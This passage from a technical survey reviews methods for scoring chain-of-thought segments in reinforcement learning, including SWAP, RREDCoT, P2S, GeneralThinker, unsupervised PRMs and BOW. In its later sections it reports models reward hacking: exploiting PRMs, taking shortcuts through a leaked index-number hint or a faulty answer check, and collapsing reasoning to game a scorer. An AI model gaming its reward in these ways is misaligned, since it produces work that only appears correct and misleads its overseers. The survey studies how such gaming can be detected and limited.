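The score differs from progress in two ways. Like a forced early answer, it reflects the policy's chance of answering correctly without further work. The logarithm also magnifies changes in small probabilities. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 scores 2.30, more than a rise from 0.06 to 0.40, even though the policy would still almost certainly answer wrongly at 0.001.

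### Shortening traces with segment gains

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these gains to make reasoning models write less. Its method, SWAP, cuts the trace about every 350 tokens, moves each cut to the next line break and allows at most 25 segments. A segment earns credit only for raising ℓ above its highest earlier value, as in the last column of the table. A policy therefore can't earn extra reward by making a mistake and repairing it, as it could when negative progress counted as zero.

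If a trace is longer than the median correct response to the same problem, SWAP divides a penalty among its segments:

    P = (length - median length) / median length
    w_t ∝ e^(-(ℓ_t - ℓ_(t-1))/τ),  with the weights adding up to 1
    reward of segment t = credit - P w_t

With τ = 1 and a trace 50 per cent too long, the three cookie segments lose 0.20, 0.04 and 0.26, so about half the penalty falls on the third, the useless remark about even numbers. These rewards apply only to responses with a correct answer, alongside GRPO's usual outcome advantage.

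The table shows averages over five mathematics test sets for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Training | Accuracy (per cent) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 9,775 |
| Outcome, with a length penalty on the whole response | 48.6 | 4,251 |
| Segment rewards only | 45.4 | 4,004 |
| Outcome and segment gains, no length penalty | 52.5 | 5,726 |
| Outcome and segment gains, penalty spread evenly | 53.4 | 4,676 |
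| SWAP | 53.4 | 3,486 |

Segment rewards alone made the model worse than it was before training. Weighting the length penalty by each segment's gain used a quarter fewer tokens than spreading it evenly, but did not raise accuracy. The table has no row for outcome rewards alone, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the segment gains add. That run appears only in the paper's training curves, where its validation accuracy was lower.

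Results also depended on segment length. With 150-token segments, accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 86.5 to 83.6 per cent, which Li and colleagues attribute to excessive penalties on many small segments with little gain. With 650-token segments, AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 33.9 to 29.0 per cent and responses grew from 4,915 to 7,658 tokens. If the limit of 25 segments held in every run, traces longer than 3,750 tokens would have needed segments longer than 150 tokens.

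### Adding a reference solution

A known solution can give credit to reasoning that is on course but not yet ready for an answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues add a second term for this in RREDCoT. With u for a reference solution, a segment's score before normalisation is

    [P(a | c_t) - P(a | c_(t-1))] + [P(u | c_t) - P(u | c_(t-1))]

The formula is written in probabilities, which would make the second term negligible. For example, a 200-token solution whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a total probability of about 4 × 10^-20. The two terms can be comparable only on a logarithmic scale, and the paper's description of its experiments suggests that it uses one.

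A single reference also covers only one route to the answer. If the reference contains "12 × 8 = 96" and the policy generates "4 × 24 = 96", the policy's correct segment may make the reference less likely and lose credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could be meaningless when a problem has several very different solutions, but they expect this to be rare in mathematics.

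Their preference for cuts at high-entropy tokens comes from the same approximation. They argue that the value of continuing, which they can't compute without sampling, is small where each possible next segment is improbable. That doesn't follow, because the value is a sum over all possible segments. If the policy has 100 equally likely ways to continue and all lead to the right answer, each has a probability of 1 per cent but the value is 1. The cuts may still be useful, but the paper doesn't include a training run with different cuts.

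RREDCoT's scores correlated fairly well with rollout estimates, especially late in the trace. Training used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RREDCoT scored 90.8 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 85.0 with GRPO, and 47.5 per cent on AIME 2026, compared with 44.2. It did slightly worse than GRPO on AIME 2025, scoring 58.3 per cent to GRPO's 60.0. The GRPO run used ordinary answer checks, while the RREDCoT run seems to have rewarded whole responses by the likelihood of the known answer, so the way RREDCoT divided credit may not explain all of the difference in results.

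Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, let the policy write its own reference. They work with reading comprehension and medical questions, whose free-text answers a simple program can't check reliably. The policy receives the question and the answer and writes several solutions, and the method keeps the one that makes the answer most likely. It then cuts each new trace into segments of equal size and scores every prefix except the last by

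    max over k of [ log P(u_k | question, prefix) - log P(u_k | question, masked prefix) ]

where u_k is the reference solution from its step k onwards. The maximum lets a prefix match any stage of the reference, and subtracting the masked version removes likelihood that the reference would have had anyway. The last segment's score is the log-probability of the known answer. Later segments count for more in the average, which leaves room for early exploration. The method uses these scores only when every attempt at a question has failed, which is when GRPO has no correct response to learn from.

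Cutting a trace into equal segments suits this score badly because a cut can fall in the middle of a step. If a prefix ends at "12 × 8 =", no later step of the reference follows naturally, so the prefix may score lower than it would one token later. Zhong and colleagues report no tests of other ways to cut the trace.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, P2S averaged 70.7 per cent on the reading test DROP, as judged by three language models. Fine-tuning followed by GRPO reached 68.4, and a method that uses the answer's likelihood as a reward for the whole response reached 67.6. On the medical questions, the three methods scored 24.3, 22.4 and 22.9 respectively. Choosing the reference at random lowered P2S's DROP result to 66.2, and weighting all segments equally lowered it to 68.0. Both results are below the 68.4 it reached without any segment scores.

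### Credit for single tokens

Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, avoid cuts. They reward a whole response by the log-probability of the known answer after its reasoning, then adjust the credit for each token y_t by

    log P(y_t | problem, answer, earlier tokens) - log P_ref(y_t | problem, earlier tokens)

where P_ref is a frozen copy of the starting policy. A token gets more credit if telling the policy the answer makes that token more likely. If both terms came from one model whose probabilities were consistent, Bayes' rule would make this equal to

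    log P(answer | problem, tokens up to t) - log P(answer | problem, tokens before t)

which is the segment score for a segment of one token. Real models need not be consistent in this way, and the frozen copy adds a further difference.

The likelihood reward alone and a right-or-wrong reward both averaged 31.5 per cent on seven mathematics and science tests. On four general knowledge tests, the likelihood reward did better, averaging 36.4 per cent against 34.6. The token adjustment raised its two averages to 34.0 and 37.0, although more than half of the gain in mathematics and science comes from solving four more problems in one competition set. Without limits, the adjustment can destabilise training, so Piao and Park clip extreme values and never let a token's adjustment reverse the sign of its response's advantage.

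### Where a trace could have stopped

A related method has the policy answer early and checks whether that answer is correct. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, took 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH. They ended the reasoning after each segment, asked for the answer and recorded the earliest prefix that gave the correct one. On average, 61 to 93 per cent of the segments came after that point, depending on the model and dataset. In six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the median number of segments needed was one.

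When GPT-4o-mini read the same prefixes, only 31 to 60 per cent of the segments were unnecessary. The gap was widest for a Qwen3 model on MATH, at 91 per cent against GPT-4o-mini's 31 per cent. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is good at extracting answers from text in its own style. It may also know many of the answers without reasoning. The test starts after the first segment, so it doesn't show whether that segment helped or the model could have answered from the problem alone. Fewer segments were unnecessary on harder problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share fell from 73 per cent on the easiest MATH problems to 46 per cent on the hardest.

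The stopping point depends on how the trace is cut into segments. Here, cuts fell at blank lines and before words such as "wait", and pieces under 12 words were merged into the previous segment. At most 80 per cent of a five-segment trace can be unnecessary, compared with 98 per cent of a 50-segment trace. Finer cuts also give more chances for a lucky correct answer, which counts even if the next prefix produces a wrong one. If each boundary has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a correct answer, the chance of getting at least one is 40 per cent with 10 boundaries and 92 per cent with 50.

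As a scoring rule, this would give all the credit to one segment and none to the checks that follow. All the traces ended correctly, so they can't show how often such checks fix a trace that would otherwise fail.

### Scores without a known answer

If nobody knows the answer, a developer can measure how sure the policy is of its own. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, compare several measures that work on a prefix:

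- Self-consistency samples eight answers from the prefix and takes the share of the most common one.
- Self-report asks the model for a confidence score, or for the probability that its answer would pass a check.
- Answer entropy closes the reasoning, starts the answer and measures the entropy of the next token. Low entropy means high confidence.

A segment's score would be the rise in the policy's confidence across it. This assumes that the policy is usually right when it is confident, which isn't true of mistakes it makes consistently. After "12 × 8 = 86", it may be as confident in the wrong answer, 5.375, as it would have been in the correct one, 6. The entropy measure also covers only one token. If the model writes numbers digit by digit, a policy that gives 12 and 17 equal probability will appear certain, because both begin with 1.

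Zhang and colleagues use these measures to detect suspicious traces, not to choose among answers, so their results don't show whether confidence can guide a search. For finished answers, selecting by self-consistency means taking a majority vote, which beat all four PRMs in the earlier comparison of label sources.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, instead use a language model's judgment of each step. They insert a plus or minus sign after the steps of a solution and read the probabilities that the model gives to those signs. If p_t is the probability of a plus after step t, the score for a first error at step j is

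    log(1 - p_j) + log p_1 + ... + log p_(j-1)

If three steps have probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 of being correct, the probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the probability of no error is 0.16. The method puts several marked solutions into one input, so earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. It then trains a PRM to choose error positions that score highly together. The joint score needed a correction because it could be misleadingly high when every solution had its error at the same position.

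"Unsupervised" here means that training uses no step labels or known answers. The method still requires training an external scorer, which adds an adapter and a new output layer to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also relies on PRM800K's existing step boundaries.

On ProcessBench, the unsupervised PRM averaged an F1 of 48.4, compared with 37.2 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time. The 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels reached 56.5. In best-of-8, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1 per cent, but nine supervised PRMs all scored between 60.0 and 60.8, so that test barely separates good scorers from mediocre ones.

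A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained by reinforcement learning with the unsupervised PRM as its only reward reached 82.9 per cent on MATH, compared with 80.1 per cent when an answer check supplied the reward. A supervised PRM with the same design and training solutions led to reward hacking within 50 iterations. A general 7-billion-parameter model eventually exploited both PRMs, so the method reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, and Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why. They also note that the method needs a base model that can already make meaningful judgments. If the model consistently rates an error as plausible, that error will get a plus sign in training too.

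### Confidence that comes before the reasoning

The answer's probability can rise because the policy has settled on an answer, even if it hasn't reasoned its way there. Zhang and colleagues created such cases with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one setting, the prompt included an answer and attributed it to a Stanford professor. In another, the question's index number was the answer, and the model learned during training to exploit this. In a third, the training reward also accepted wrong answers divisible by 5. The researchers counted a trace as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the faulty check.

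Confidence tended to be high from the start in shortcut traces, while it rose gradually in the others. The table shows how well a trace's average confidence separates the two kinds in mathematics for one model. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means confidence was lower in shortcut traces.

| Measure | Professor's hint | Index number | Faulty check |
|---|---|---|---|
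| Likelihood of the known answer | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Self-consistency | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Self-reported chance of passing | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Answer entropy | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Scoring segments by the known answer's likelihood failed under the faulty check because the shortcuts there led the policy to commit early to wrong answers.

Segment scores depend on when the policy commits to an answer. If a hint in the prompt raises the probability of 6 to 0.90 before the trace begins, all later segments together can gain at most log(1/0.90) = 0.11, however good they are. If the policy instead opens with "This looks like 6" and the probability jumps from 0.05 to 0.90, that guess scores 2.89 and the multiplication that justifies it scores almost nothing. Limiting the scores to correct responses, as SWAP does, does not prevent this when the guess is right.

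Scoring against the later steps of a reference solution should help, since stating 6 raises the probability of "12 × 8 = 96" less than the line that leads up to it does. Another option is to set aside traces where confidence starts high. This works best on difficult problems, which Zhang and colleagues selected for their mathematics tests. On ordinary problems it would wrongly flag many traces, because some reasoning models can often answer correctly after a single segment.

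### A scorer that can see the problem

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, prove that an ideal scorer would give the reasoning no credit at all. In their setting, a policy reads a context C, writes reasoning τ about the next word, and gets a reward based on the probability of the true next word Y. The policy writes τ from C alone, so τ contains no information about Y that C lacks. For a scorer that sees both and uses them perfectly,

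    P(Y | C, τ) = P(Y | C)
    reward = log P(Y | C), the same for every τ

A reward that is the same for all reasoning favors none of it, so the expected update to the reasoning is zero. The same argument applies to mathematics. The cookie problem determines its answer, so a perfect scorer would give 6 a probability of 1 from the start, and every segment's gain would be zero.

Real policies are imperfect scorers. The rise from 0.06 to 0.40 in the example can happen because the policy can't reliably do all the arithmetic in one pass over the problem, and the written product leaves it less to compute. The theorem implies that the scores shrink as a policy gets better at answering directly, which fits the finding by Zhai and colleagues that a larger share of the trace is unnecessary on easier problems.

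As a remedy, *BOW* shows a frozen scorer only the reasoning, so any useful information has to appear there. The policy can still score well by copying the problem into its reasoning, after which a perfect scorer again needs nothing else, or by naming the answer. Shen and colleagues saw reasoning collapse into naming a few candidate words, and added a penalty when the scorer's predictions strayed too far from those it would make from the context.

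The experiments modestly support the remedy. The table shows averages over ten reasoning tests. The information-gain reward is the increase in the true word's log-probability, as measured by a scorer that is given the context.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| Information gain, context visible | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Scorer sees only the reasoning | 69.7 | 68.2 |
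| The same, with the penalty | 70.8 | 67.4 |

Hiding the context made no difference for Qwen and added 1.3 points for Llama. The two rewards also used different scorers in the Qwen runs. Next-word training may not improve scores on these tests at all, so the flat results for information gain are weak evidence that its scorer did not use the reasoning.

A developer can check for that by replacing a prefix's reasoning with text from another problem and measuring the answer's probability again. If it hardly changes, the score is coming from the problem. P2S builds a similar comparison into the score of every segment but the last by subtracting the likelihood under a masked prefix. If the policy ignores the reasoning, those scores come out near zero, but the last segment's score can still be misleadingly high.
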